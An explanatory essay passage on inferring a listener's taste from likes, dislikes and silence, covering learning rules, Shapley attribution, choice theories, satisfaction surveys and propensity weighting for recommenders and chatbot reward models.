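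Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule in 1972 that accounts for it. Each signal i has a strength V_i, and after each trial every signal that was present changes by

ΔV_i = α(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the outcome, ΣV is the total strength of the signals present, and α is a learning rate that combines the original's separate rates for the signal and the outcome. The term in brackets is the surprise, the gap between what happened and what the learner predicted. The strengths of absent signals don't change.

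For songs, the signals are features, and λ is 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike. Let α be 0.2. The table compares a learner with no history to one that has already seen the listener like ten songs with a driving rhythm and neither of the other two features:

| | Driving rhythm | Female vocals | Verse-chorus structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history, after one like of the full song | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
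| No history, after many likes of the full song | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After ten likes for the rhythm alone | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Then one like of the full song | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Then many likes of the full song | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With no history, the voice gets a credit of 0.20 from its first like. If the learner has already learned that the listener likes the rhythm, the voice gets only 0.02, and its credit never rises above 0.04, however many times the listener likes the full song.

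Blocking is reasonable if the aim is to predict verdicts. The rhythm was enough to predict the like, so the learner has no evidence about whether the voice contributed. Kamin found that the light was no longer blocked if the shock became much stronger when he introduced the light. A like can't become stronger, so even if the listener loves the new voice, the learner won't find out from a song that would have been liked anyway.

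The credit also depends on the order of the songs. The voice ends with a credit of 0.04 if ten likes for the rhythm alone come before ten likes for the full song, and 0.33 if the order is reversed. The rhythm ends with 0.93 either way. If a generator starts with plain songs and adds features later, the added features will therefore tend to get too little credit.

These differences fade with a low learning rate and many songs in mixed order, provided that the features vary separately. The rule then approaches the ordinary least-squares fit, the set of weights that minimizes the total squared prediction error. If two features always appear together, each verdict changes both weights by the same amount, so any initial gap between them remains.

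### Bayesian updating

A Bayesian learner keeps a range of possible values for each weight, with a probability for each value, and updates the probabilities after every verdict. This takes more calculation, but it lets the learner represent uncertainty about which feature earned a like.

Suppose the learner begins with independent standard normal distributions for the three weights. Each is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the listener is as likely to enjoy a feature as to dislike it. The threshold is zero, and the listener's choices follow a probit model:

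P(like) = Φ(w·x)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model is the same as the earlier logistic one except that the noise is normal, with a standard deviation of 1.

The listener likes the full song, so the sum of the three weights and the noise must be positive. Before the verdict, this sum had a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2. Because the sum is normally distributed, learning that it is positive raises its mean by 0.798 standard deviations, or about 1.6. The three weights and the noise were equally uncertain, so each accounts for a quarter of the increase. The mean of each weight rises to 0.40, and the noise accounts for the remaining 0.40.

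The estimates are still very uncertain. The standard deviation of each weight has fallen only from 1 to 0.92, and the probability that the listener enjoys the driving rhythm has risen from one half to two thirds. If the song had 50 features instead of three, each weight would gain 0.11 and the probability would rise only to about 54%.

The like also gives the weights a correlation of about −0.19 with each other, because they are competing explanations for it. If the learner found that the rhythm had contributed little, it would give more credit to the voice and the structure.

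Now the listener dislikes a song with the same rhythm and voice but no verse-chorus structure. The table shows where this leaves each of the rules so far, with α = 0.2 for Rescorla-Wagner:

| Rule | Driving rhythm | Female vocals | Verse-chorus structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit everything present | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rescorla-Wagner | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Bayesian | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.64 |

These scores are on different scales, but all three rules now score the structure highest. Only the Bayesian learner raised the structure's credit after the second song, from 0.40 to 0.64, even though that song lacked the structure. The dislike was evidence against the rhythm and the voice, so they became less plausible explanations of the earlier like. Something must explain that like, so the structure and the noise gained the credit that the rhythm and the voice lost, an effect statisticians call explaining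 away.

The Bayesian figures come from a Gaussian approximation, which replaces the learner's beliefs after the first verdict with a normal distribution that has the same means and correlations. The exact means are −0.10, −0.10 and 0.66, so the approximation introduces little error here.

An exact Bayesian learner reaches the same conclusion whatever order the verdicts come in. If the listener likes the full song and then a song with only the driving rhythm, the mean for the rhythm rises to 0.78 and the means for the voice and the structure fall from 0.40 to 0.32. Reversing the two songs gives the same final numbers. The Rescorla-Wagner rule would leave its estimates for the voice and the structure unchanged after the rhythm-only song, because neither feature was in it.

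Blocking happens here too, but it is milder. Suppose that after earlier songs, the learner estimates the rhythm's weight at about 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A like for the full song then raises the mean of the voice's weight by 0.14 instead of 0.40. The estimate for the rhythm barely changes, because a verdict generally moves uncertain weights the most and the rhythm's weight has little uncertainty left.

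Falke and Lehnen tested a cruder version of this idea, which blamed each component in proportion to its uncertainty about its answer. On the first dataset, this raised the share of fully correct interpretations to 75.4%, slightly below their other method. They point out that it relies entirely on the system being uncertain when it might be wrong. A Bayesian learner also needs realistic uncertainty. If it starts out nearly certain that structure doesn't matter, it will keep crediting rhythm and voice for likes that were due to structure.

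The starting assumptions matter most when there are few verdicts. The example treated the threshold as known, but a learner usually has to estimate it too. If the learner starts out as uncertain about the threshold as about each weight, the first like raises each feature's mean by only 0.36, because the listener may just be easy to please. Independence is also an assumption. If most people who enjoy a driving rhythm also enjoy a certain kind of voice, a learner whose prior includes this pattern, such as one based on other listeners' tastes, will divide the credit differently.

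### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, devised a method in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. The method can also divide a song's score among its features, if the learner knows what score every combination of features would get.

Let N be the set of n features in the song, and let v(S) be the score of a version with only the features in S. The Shapley value of feature i is

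φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. If the features are added one at a time, the Shapley value of i is the average change in the score when i is added, taken over all possible orders.

It is the only method that satisfies four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the full song and a version with none of the features.
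- **Symmetry:** two features that contribute equally to every combination get equal credit.
- **Null player:** a feature that never changes the score gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if a score is the sum of two other scores, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits for those two.

For the listener with weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.3, the Shapley values of the song's utility equal the weights. The values are different if the score is the probability of a like. With a threshold of 1, that probability is 27% for a song with none of the features and 67% for the full song. The rhythm gets 35 percentage points of the difference, the voice gets 11, and the structure gets −6. Structure therefore gets negative credit even though the listener probably likes the song, which is the correct result for a feature the listener only tolerates.

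Equal credit can hide important differences, though. Suppose one listener likes a song only if it has both a driving rhythm and female vocals. For another, either is enough. Neither listener cares about structure. Score a like as 1 and a dislike as 0:

| | Needs both | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| Driving rhythm only | 0 | 1 |
| Female vocals only | 0 | 1 |
| Both features | 1 | 1 |
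| Shapley value of the rhythm | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value of the voice | ½ | ½ |
| Verdict if the voice is removed | dislike | like |

For the listener who needs both features, the one added second gets all the credit, while for the listener who needs only one, the one added first gets it. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so all the Shapley values are one half. But removing the voice would lose the first listener's like and not affect the second's. Because the values are the same for both listeners, a generator can't use them to predict whether a listener would still like the song with a male singer.

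A direct removal test does distinguish the two cases. It credits each feature with the drop in score when that feature alone is removed, which is 1 for each feature in the first case and 0 for each in the second. Falke and Lehnen's method of swapping one component's answer works on this principle. But the credits no longer add up to the score being divided. They total 2 for the first listener and 0 for the second, though each gave one like.

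### Compared with what?

Calculating a Shapley value requires deciding what replaces a missing feature. A song without female vocals might have a male singer or no singer. The replacement is often an average over many songs, so the credit depends on which songs are included.

In the additive model, a feature's credit for a song's utility is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value in this song and its average in the comparison songs. Suppose that on one service 90% of songs have a driving rhythm, half have female vocals and 80% have a verse-chorus structure. The same listener and song now give different credits:

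| Comparison | Driving rhythm | Female vocals | Verse-chorus structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A song with none of the features | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| The average song on this service | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

When this song is compared with the average song, the voice gets more credit than the rhythm, even though the listener cares three times as much about rhythm. Both rows are correct. The first is useful for deciding what a new song should contain, and the second for explaining why this song did better than the service's usual output. A driving rhythm can't explain much of that difference because almost every song has one.

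### Explaining a model and explaining a person

The calculation for three features needs the scores of eight versions of the song, but the listener has judged only one. In practice, the other scores come from a model that the learner has already fitted to past verdicts. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, explains how such a model reached its score, which may have little to do with why the listener pressed like.

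The earlier learner with reversed weights matched all twenty verdicts by crediting the voice, although the listener cared only about rhythm. For a driving song with a female singer, compared with a slow song by a male singer, the Shapley values of the learner's score are 2 for the voice and 0 for the rhythm. These values explain the model's score exactly but are completely wrong about the listener's taste.

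Even as explanations of a model, Shapley values may not answer the questions people ask. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (published in PNAS in 2024) for every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of comparison examples, called the baseline. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the credit it would get if its own function were the whole model.

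They consider how the output changes when one feature changes a little. For example, a developer might want to know whether making a 120-beats-per-minute song slightly faster would raise its predicted score. Credit may not answer this, even when tempo is the only feature. In that case, completeness fixes tempo's credit as the song's score minus the average score. If two models both give the song 0.7 and have an average of 0.4, tempo gets a credit of 0.3 in both, but one model's score could be rising at 120 beats per minute while the other's is falling.

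The theorem extends this to models with many features, under two main assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline examples lie outside the range of changes being considered.
- The developer knows only that the model belongs to a rich class. For any behaviour near the current value, the class must include models that behave that way there and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size typically meet this condition.

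Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model can then combine any behaviour near the song with any credit for the feature. They construct such a model by leaving its behaviour near the song unchanged and adjusting it far away, where the baseline examples are. So tempo can get the same credit whether the model's score rises or falls with tempo near the song. A test that uses only this credit can't be guaranteed to distinguish the two cases better than random guessing.

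This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean every SHAP value is misleading. The theorem doesn't apply if the developer knows the model is linear, because most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. It also doesn't directly cover features that are only on or off, like the three in the song, although the example of the two listeners shows a similar problem with them.

The problem also arises in less extreme cases. For a simple family of one-feature curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the researchers proved that the sign of the credit is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained neural networks on real datasets, varied one feature at a time, and compared the change in output with what the credits implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at identifying which direction would raise the output and which features the output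 was sensitive to. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that crediting features one at a time can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that crediting groups can succeed where this fails. For the listener who needs both features, a learner that credits groups would credit "driving rhythm with female vocals" as a unit, much as Minsky recommended crediting groups of instructions.

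Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know, changing the input accordingly, and running the model many times. A developer can get a model's scores for a thousand versions of a song without anyone listening to them. But if the question is about the listener, a person has to hear them.

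## Liking, not minding and tolerating

Even if a person hears every version of a song, their verdicts may not show how they feel about each feature, because people can give the same verdict to songs they enjoy by different amounts. A feature of a liked song may have helped it, made no difference, or counted against it without losing the like. These three attitudes and outright refusal affect utility and the verdict differently:

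| Attitude to the feature | Effect on utility | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | raises it | can turn a dislike into a like |
| Not minding | none | none |
| Tolerating | lowers it, but not below the threshold | none |
| Refusing | keeps it below the threshold, whatever else the song has | always a dislike |

Whether a listener likes a feature or doesn't mind it depends only on the feature's weight, but whether they tolerate it also depends on the rest of the song. Suppose a listener with a threshold of 1 values a driving rhythm at 2, vocals at −0.5 and a long introduction at −0.6. This listener will like a song with a driving rhythm and vocals (1.5) or a driving rhythm and a long introduction (1.4), but not a song with all three (0.9).

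### Three listeners with the same verdicts

Ana, Ben and Cara all value a driving rhythm at 2 and have a threshold of 1. Ana likes vocals (+0.5), Ben doesn't mind them (0) and Cara would rather do without them (−0.5). There are four kinds of song:

| Song | Utility for Ana | Utility for Ben | Utility for Cara | Verdict from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, with vocals | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | like |
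| Driving, instrumental | 2 | 2 | 2 | like |
| Slow, with vocals | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | dislike |
| Slow, instrumental | 0 | 0 | 0 | dislike |

Without noise, a service could play these songs a thousand times and never find out who likes vocals.

The verdicts match because the driving songs are well above the threshold and the slow ones are well below it. Songs closer to the threshold would reveal the differences between the three listeners. Suppose a milder rhythm is worth 1.2 to each of them. All three like the instrumental, but adding vocals lowers Cara's utility to 0.7 and she presses dislike. If the rhythm is worth only 0.8, all three dislike the instrumental, and adding vocals changes only Ana's verdict to like. So the most informative songs are those a listener only just likes or only just rejects, and a generator designed to please the listener is unlikely to make them.

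### Does noise reveal how much a feature matters?

Noise can reveal what noise-free verdicts hide, as in the earlier example of a mild preference for a female voice. But how many verdicts would it take?

Assume the probit model with a noise standard deviation of 1, so the probability of a like is Φ(utility − threshold). The last column below gives the number of verdicts a learner needs on each version, instrumental and vocal, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level:

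| Listener | Likes driving instrumentals | Likes driving songs with vocals | Verdicts needed on each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, rhythm worth 2 | 84% | 93% | about 180 |
| Ben, rhythm worth 2 | 84% | 84% | no difference to find |
| Cara, rhythm worth 2 | 84% | 69% | about 120 |
| Cara, rhythm worth 4 | 99.9% | 99.4% | about 2,500 |

These figures come from the standard approximation for comparing two proportions, p1 and p2:

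n ≈ 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Cara's distaste for vocals takes fewer verdicts to detect than Ana's equally strong enjoyment of them. Vocals move Cara's like rate towards 50%, where a change in utility affects the rate most, and Ana's towards 100%, where it affects the rate less.

In the last row, the like button is saturated. Nearly every song gets a like, so further differences in utility hardly affect the rate. Cara minds vocals just as much as before, but she enjoys the rhythm so much that she almost never presses dislike. At ten verdicts a day, a learner would need more than three weeks to detect her distaste if the rhythm is worth 2, and more than 16 months if it is worth 4. These estimates also assume that the songs are otherwise identical and that her taste doesn't change.

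### When comparisons help

Now suppose Cara hears a driving song in both versions and picks the one she prefers. The rhythm is the same in both, so it cancels out. If each song's utility has its own noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of √2. The probability that she picks the instrumental is then

Φ(0.5/√2) ≈ 64%

This probability is the same whether the rhythm is worth 2, 4 or 40. About 100 such choices are enough to distinguish it from an even split, with the same 80% power and 5% significance level. Each choice requires two songs, so the fair comparison is between the numbers of songs Cara has to hear:

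| Value of the rhythm to Cara | Songs heard, using likes and dislikes | Songs heard, using comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | about 190 | about 200 |
| 2 | about 240 | about 200 |
| 4 | about 5,000 | about 200 |

In the first row, the instrumental is just above her threshold and the vocal version is just below it, so single verdicts work as well as comparisons. Comparisons are better almost entirely because they avoid saturation, so they help most with listeners who like nearly everything they hear.

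Comparisons can saturate too, if the songs differ in something else the listener cares about much more. When the rhythm is worth 4, Cara prefers a driving song with vocals to a slow instrumental 99.3% of the time. Ben, who doesn't mind vocals, makes the same choice 99.8% of the time. It would again take a very large number of choices to tell them apart.

Comparisons also don't reveal the threshold, because someone who refuses vocals altogether would pick the instrumental too. To establish that Cara tolerates vocals, a learner needs a comparison showing that she prefers the version without them and a verdict showing that she still likes the version with them.

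### Good enough

The additive model assumes that a listener has a precise utility for each song and that the button reduces that utility to a yes or no. But according to some theories of choice, people often don't weigh everything up.

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, pointed out that there was no evidence that people perform the calculations economists attributed to them when a choice is at all complex. He proposed that they may simply sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, which he later called satisficing. In two chess positions he examined, looking only for a clearly good outcome cut the number of lines of play to consider from about 10^24 to fewer than 100.

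Simon's main example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, so offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory. The obvious objection is that the seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replied that the seller may receive offers one at a time and have to accept or reject each before seeing the next, in which case the seller never chooses between $16,000 and $25,000.

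Songs also arrive one at a time. If listeners satisfice, a like means only that a song was good enough. The threshold for "good enough", which psychologists call the aspiration level, can change. Suppose a run of excellent songs raises Cara's threshold from 1 to 1.8. She now dislikes driving songs with vocals (1.5) but still likes driving instrumentals (2). A learner that assumes a fixed threshold would wrongly conclude that she has turned against vocals, which she never liked but used to tolerate.

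### Vetoes

The psychologist Amos Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects (1972) goes further and removes trade-offs between features. As Kohli and Jedidi (2015) describe it in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, a person choosing among several options picks one aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. The person repeats this with other aspects until one option remains.

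Suppose a buyer is choosing between two equally good recordings of the same Beethoven symphony and one recording of a Debussy suite. The buyer cares equally about Beethoven and Debussy and hardly at all about which Beethoven recording to get. Elimination by aspects predicts that the buyer picks Debussy about half the time and each Beethoven recording about a quarter of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula, extended to three options, would predict a third for each record if their utilities were equal.

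"No vocals" can be an aspect too. Once a listener picks it, they reject any song with vocals, however good its rhythm. If a fourth listener, Dev, always checks for vocals first, Dev refuses them in the sense defined above. A single dislike doesn't show whether a listener refuses vocals or just strongly dislikes them. A listener who values vocals at −1.5 would dislike a vocal song whose rhythm is worth 2, just as Dev would. If the rhythm were worth 4, that listener would like the song, but Dev still wouldn't.

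If two songs differ only in that one has vocals, "no vocals" is the only aspect that can separate them. Elimination by aspects therefore predicts that Cara would pick the instrumental every time, however little she minded vocals. The additive model with noise predicts that she would pick it 64% of the time. Ten choices would usually be enough to show which prediction is closer.

The theory's implications for a like are less clear, because Tversky was describing choices among options, not verdicts on one. A natural extension is that a listener checks a song against whichever aspects come to mind and presses like if it passes. Tversky thought the order in which people consider aspects is fixed on any one occasion but changes between occasions with their state of mind. On this view, someone might like a song with vocals because they weren't thinking about vocals at the time, rather than because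 they weighed the vocals and decided the rhythm made up for them.

### Must-haves and delights

Noriaki Kano, a Japanese researcher on product quality, proposed in the 1980s that features differ in how people react when they are missing. People take a must-have feature for granted but complain if it is missing. A delighting feature pleases them, but they don't miss it if it isn't there. Respondents to Kano's questionnaire therefore say how they would feel if a product had each feature and how they would feel if it didn't. The usual answer options are that they would like it, would expect it, would be neutral, could live with it or would dislike it. These options separate liking, not minding and tolerating, which a like button merges.

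For many listeners, clean sound is probably a must-have. Almost every song they like will have it, so it doesn't explain why they liked one song more than another, but its absence may fully explain a dislike. A learner that compares clean songs with distorted ones will correctly give clean sound a large weight. That weight doesn't mean that even cleaner sound would please the listener more, because the benefit stops once the sound is good enough.

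A feature that delights the listener causes the opposite problem. An unexpected key change might be their favourite moment in a song, but it may get little credit if they would have pressed like without it.

### Wanting and liking

People usually want to hear the songs they like, but wanting and liking may be separate processes. The evidence comes mainly from studies of animals and food. In the 1980s, most researchers believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced the pleasure of a reward. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they did too, until experiments on taste changed their minds.

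In these experiments, researchers put a taste directly into an animal's mouth and recorded its facial reaction. The animal didn't have to approach the food or choose to eat it, so the reaction could measure pleasure separately from motivation. Researchers then destroyed the animals' dopamine pathways with a neurotoxin or blocked their dopamine receptors with drugs. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, such treatments change how much animals choose to eat but may leave their facial reactions to the taste unchanged. Berridge interprets this to mean that dopamine drives wanting, and that an animal can lose much of its wanting while its liking stays the same.

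If this carries over to music, replaying a song is evidence of wanting, and a listener might replay a catchy song without enjoying it much. A like is harder to classify. The listener gives it in response to a song they have just heard, which suggests liking. But pressing the like button is a voluntary action, and on a service that uses likes to choose the next song, it is also a way to ask for more.

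Edmund Rolls disputes how separate wanting and liking are. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he argues that the same definition of a reward explains both the effort to get it and the feeling on receiving it, and that this arrangement is simpler for evolution to produce. If so, wanting and liking should usually occur together, and it would matter less which of them a like reflects.

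### Growing to like a feature

Repetition can also change a listener's weights. In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc described the mere exposure effect, in which people tend to like something more the more often they encounter it. The review *Neural Correlates of Familiarity in Music Listening* notes that psychologists had applied the idea to music long before then.

Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, had participants listen to 40 pieces 28 times each over about four weeks and rate their liking along the way. Experts had sorted the pieces into four levels of complexity. Liking kept rising at all four levels, although many theories predict that it rises with familiarity to a peak and then falls.

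Hearing music repeatedly can make people like it more, even if they aren't trying to remember it. In *Listen, Learn, Like!*, participants heard some melodies more often than others and then, during a brain scan, rated how much they liked them. They preferred the ones they had heard most often, although nobody had yet told them that there would be a memory test.

These experiments repeated the same pieces, whereas a generator mostly plays new ones. But *Atonal Music*, a review of why people enjoy music without a key, argues that familiarity with a style also contributes to liking, because listeners learn what to expect. A generator that gives every song a similar singer might have the same effect. After a month of such songs, Cara's weight for vocals might have risen from −0.5 to 0, and a learner that had wrongly recorded her as liking vocals would be closer to the truth. Exposure might also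 change her taste while it is being measured from noise, since that would take 240 verdicts, or 24 days at ten a day, almost as long as Madison and Schiölde's experiment.

### Behaviour and stated satisfaction

Video services can survey viewers moments after a video, so they have studied the gap between what people do and how satisfied they are. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes three people who watch a long video to the end. One then scrolls on, one presses like and one presses dislike. A service that relied on watch time alone would count all three as equally pleased.

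Chang and colleagues built a model for YouTube Shorts that estimates, from a viewer's behaviour, how much they consume, how readily they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. Their ranking score leaves out how readily people respond, because pressing a button is evidence of preference only if we know which button it was. In a live test, the model raised the service's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%.

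Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) measures the gap between inferred and stated interests. Meta asked randomly chosen viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they had just seen matched their interests, then compared the answers with its existing rules for inferring interests. When those rules identified a video as a match, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. The rules also found only 45.4% of the videos that viewers considered a match. A model trained on the survey answers raised these figures to 63.2% and 66.1%, though more than a third of its predicted matches were still wrong. The older rules did more than count likes, so the 48.3% figure doesn't measure how accurately a like indicates interest.

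The result also depends on the survey question. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (*Retentive Relevance*, 2025) asked people on a large social media platform how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. The 63,708 answers shared little information with likes, comments or watch time. Adding them to a model that already used such behaviour raised its accuracy at predicting who would come back the next day from 78% to 83%. Asking whether the video matched the person's interests raised accuracy only to 78.2%, and asking whether it was worth their time didn't raise it at all. The question about returning is closer to wanting, and the one about whether a video was worth the time is closer to liking.

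*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a survey at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. A single question at the bottom of the screen asked "Are you satisfied with this video?", and viewers could answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appeared only after a viewer had watched at least seven seconds or half of the video. Kuaishou showed it on about 0.5% of views, and viewers responded less than 2% of the time, or under one answer per 10,000 views.

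The answers broadly agreed with behaviour. People had engaged less than usual with videos they said left them dissatisfied, and more than usual with videos they said left them satisfied. Li and colleagues don't report how often a person's answer contradicted their behaviour.

They did test whether the answers were useful. They gave the recommendation model a separate set of parameters to learn from the survey, so that the far more plentiful behavioural data wouldn't drown it out, and ran the new system for seven days in two parts of the service:

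| Change compared with the existing system | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Likes | +0.50% | +0.24% |
| Satisfied answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |

Satisfaction and engagement rose together, which suggests that the two are compatible and that the survey added information that the behavioural data lacked. But the new system also had a larger model, so the live test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the survey answers.

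*SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier dataset from a short-video platform that asked viewers whether they were satisfied with videos they had watched. Of the answers, 44,172 were satisfied and 17,854 (29%) were dissatisfied. The platform counts a view as a click once it passes a certain length, and many of the clicks were on videos that the viewer was dissatisfied with. The dissatisfied share could be quite different across all views, because the platform chose which videos to ask about and viewers chose whether to answer.

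People's general descriptions of their interests also match their behaviour only in part. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), a study of 698 news readers, the category a reader clicked most was among their stated interests 77% of the time. But readers' stated interests missed much of the variety in what they read, and the overlap with their most-clicked categories averaged only 0.23 on a scale from 0 (no categories in common) to 1 (identical lists).

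Asking about satisfaction avoids some of the problems with behaviour, but a yes-or-no answer has a threshold just as a like does. Cara would say she was satisfied with a driving song with vocals, because she enjoys it even though she would like it slightly more without them. A finer scale could capture the difference. If she could report her utility directly, with the same noise as before and no upper limit, about 63 ratings of each version would reveal her distaste for vocals, however much she enjoyed the rhythm. A five-point scale is coarser, and someone who loves the rhythm may give both versions a 5. Meta collected answers on such a scale but reduced them to two categories before training its model, partly to make them less noisy. If a 4 and a 5 both count as a match, this also discards the difference between them, which may be the only sign that a listener is tolerating something.

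## When the listener says nothing

Every song in the examples so far got a verdict, but in practice most get none. *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of eleven months of records from a million users of the streaming service Yandex Music. It contains about 1.9 likes and 0.25 dislikes for every 100 listens. Verdicts on chatbots are also rare. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 Google developers using an AI coding assistant left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Users of Meta's chatbot leave a Love reaction on about 0.1% of messages.

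Nam and colleagues attribute this to people having little reason to interrupt their work to press a button. Satisfied people may have even less reason, since a listener who enjoys a song can let it play. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages to a chatbot, and notes that people often end the conversation once they have what they wanted.

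### Why silence is not dislike

Silence doesn't always mean dislike. Counting it as dislike is the simplest approach, but on Yandex Music this would imply that people disliked 98% of their listens, although they found about half of the songs without a recommendation. Someone who has liked a song also has no reason to press like again each time it plays.

In *Evaluating Music Recommendations with Binary Feedback for Multiple Stakeholders*, Stoikov and Wen (2021) avoided silence with their app, Piki, which plays 30-second clips that users can't skip and pays them small amounts for completing sets of ratings. Users liked 39% of the clips. On Yandex Music, where verdicts are optional, 89% of verdicts are likes. The two services play different songs to different people, but we would expect this gap if people mostly rate songs they enjoy.

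Stoikov and Wen then trained a recommender on likes, treating unrated songs as dislikes, and users liked 50.1% of the songs it picked from a test set. When it was trained on likes and real dislikes instead, users liked 59.6%.

### A false taste for speed

Whether a like appears in the log depends on the listener's taste and on their feedback propensity, the probability that they press any button at all on a given item. Suppose a service has only a like button. Let p(x) be the probability that the listener likes a song with features x, and e(x) the probability that they press the button if they do. The log then shows a like with probability

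s(x) = p(x) · e(x)

Suppose a listener likes half of all fast songs and half of all slow ones. They play fast songs at a desk, with the app open, and slow songs while falling asleep. They press the like button on 10% of the fast songs they like and 2% of the slow ones. The log therefore shows likes on 5% of fast songs and 1% of slow songs.

A learner that treats silence as dislike will infer a strong taste for speed, even though the listener has no preference about tempo. This would happen with any of the earlier rules for dividing credit, and a longer log would only make the learner more confident.

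### Inverse propensity weighting

If the propensities are known, the learner can correct for them by weighting each like by 1/e. A like on a slow song then counts as 50, because the listener presses the button for only one in 50 of the slow songs they enjoy.

| | Fast songs | Slow songs |
|---|---|---|
| Songs played | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Likes in the log | 50 | 10 |
| Propensity | 10% | 2% |
| Weight of each like | 10 | 50 |
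| Estimated songs liked | 500 | 500 |

The learner also has to correct the number of dislikes. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) does this with negative weights. The learner first counts every silent song as a dislike, then subtracts 1/e − 1 dislikes for each like. The 990 silent slow songs start as 990 dislikes, and each of the ten likes removes 49, which leaves 500.

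This method, inverse propensity weighting, was already common in survey sampling and medical statistics when Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues applied it to recommenders in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016). They proved that the weighted estimate is correct on average as long as every propensity is above zero. The condition is needed because if the listener never pressed the button on slow songs, there would be no likes for those songs to weight.

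They also tested it on film ratings where they knew every rating but revealed only about 5%, with high ratings more likely to be revealed. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. An unweighted average over the revealed ratings gave errors of 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked better. The weighted estimates matched the true errors.

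The main drawback is that large weights magnify random variation. The number of likes in 1,000 slow songs typically varies by about three from one log to the next, and each like counts for 50 songs. The estimate that the listener likes 50% of slow songs therefore has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, compared with 7 for fast songs.

Wrong propensities also cause large errors. If the learner puts the propensity for slow songs at 4% instead of 2%, it will estimate that the listener likes only 25% of them. At 1%, it will estimate that the listener likes them all. If it uses the overall average of 6% for every song, it will estimate that the listener likes 83% of fast songs and 17% of slow ones, so the listener will still falsely appear to prefer fast songs.

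Developers can use the same weights to train reward models for chatbots. Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM* (March 2026), train one on clicks, copies and upvotes. Some of this feedback is mistaken, and people respond mostly to replies they feel strongly about, so the training objective models the mistakes explicitly and uses propensity weights to correct for the selective responses. They report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of chatbot safety. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses the name CausalRM for a different method, which is meant to stop reward models from rewarding irrelevant features such as length.

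### Estimating taste and propensity together

A music service doesn't normally know its listeners' propensities. ImplicitRM, a method from an overlapping group of researchers, tries to learn them along with the preferences. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe it for chatbot users who may or may not copy a reply. They write the observed feedback as

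Y = Y* · T

Y* is 1 if the person likes the item, T is 1 if they are disposed to act, and Y is 1 if the log shows a positive response. This gives four groups, shown here for the listener's fast songs:

| Group | Y* | T | In the log | Share of all fast songs | Share of silent fast songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, active | 1 | 1 | like | 5% | 0% |
| Disliked, active | 0 | 1 | nothing | 5% | 5.3% |
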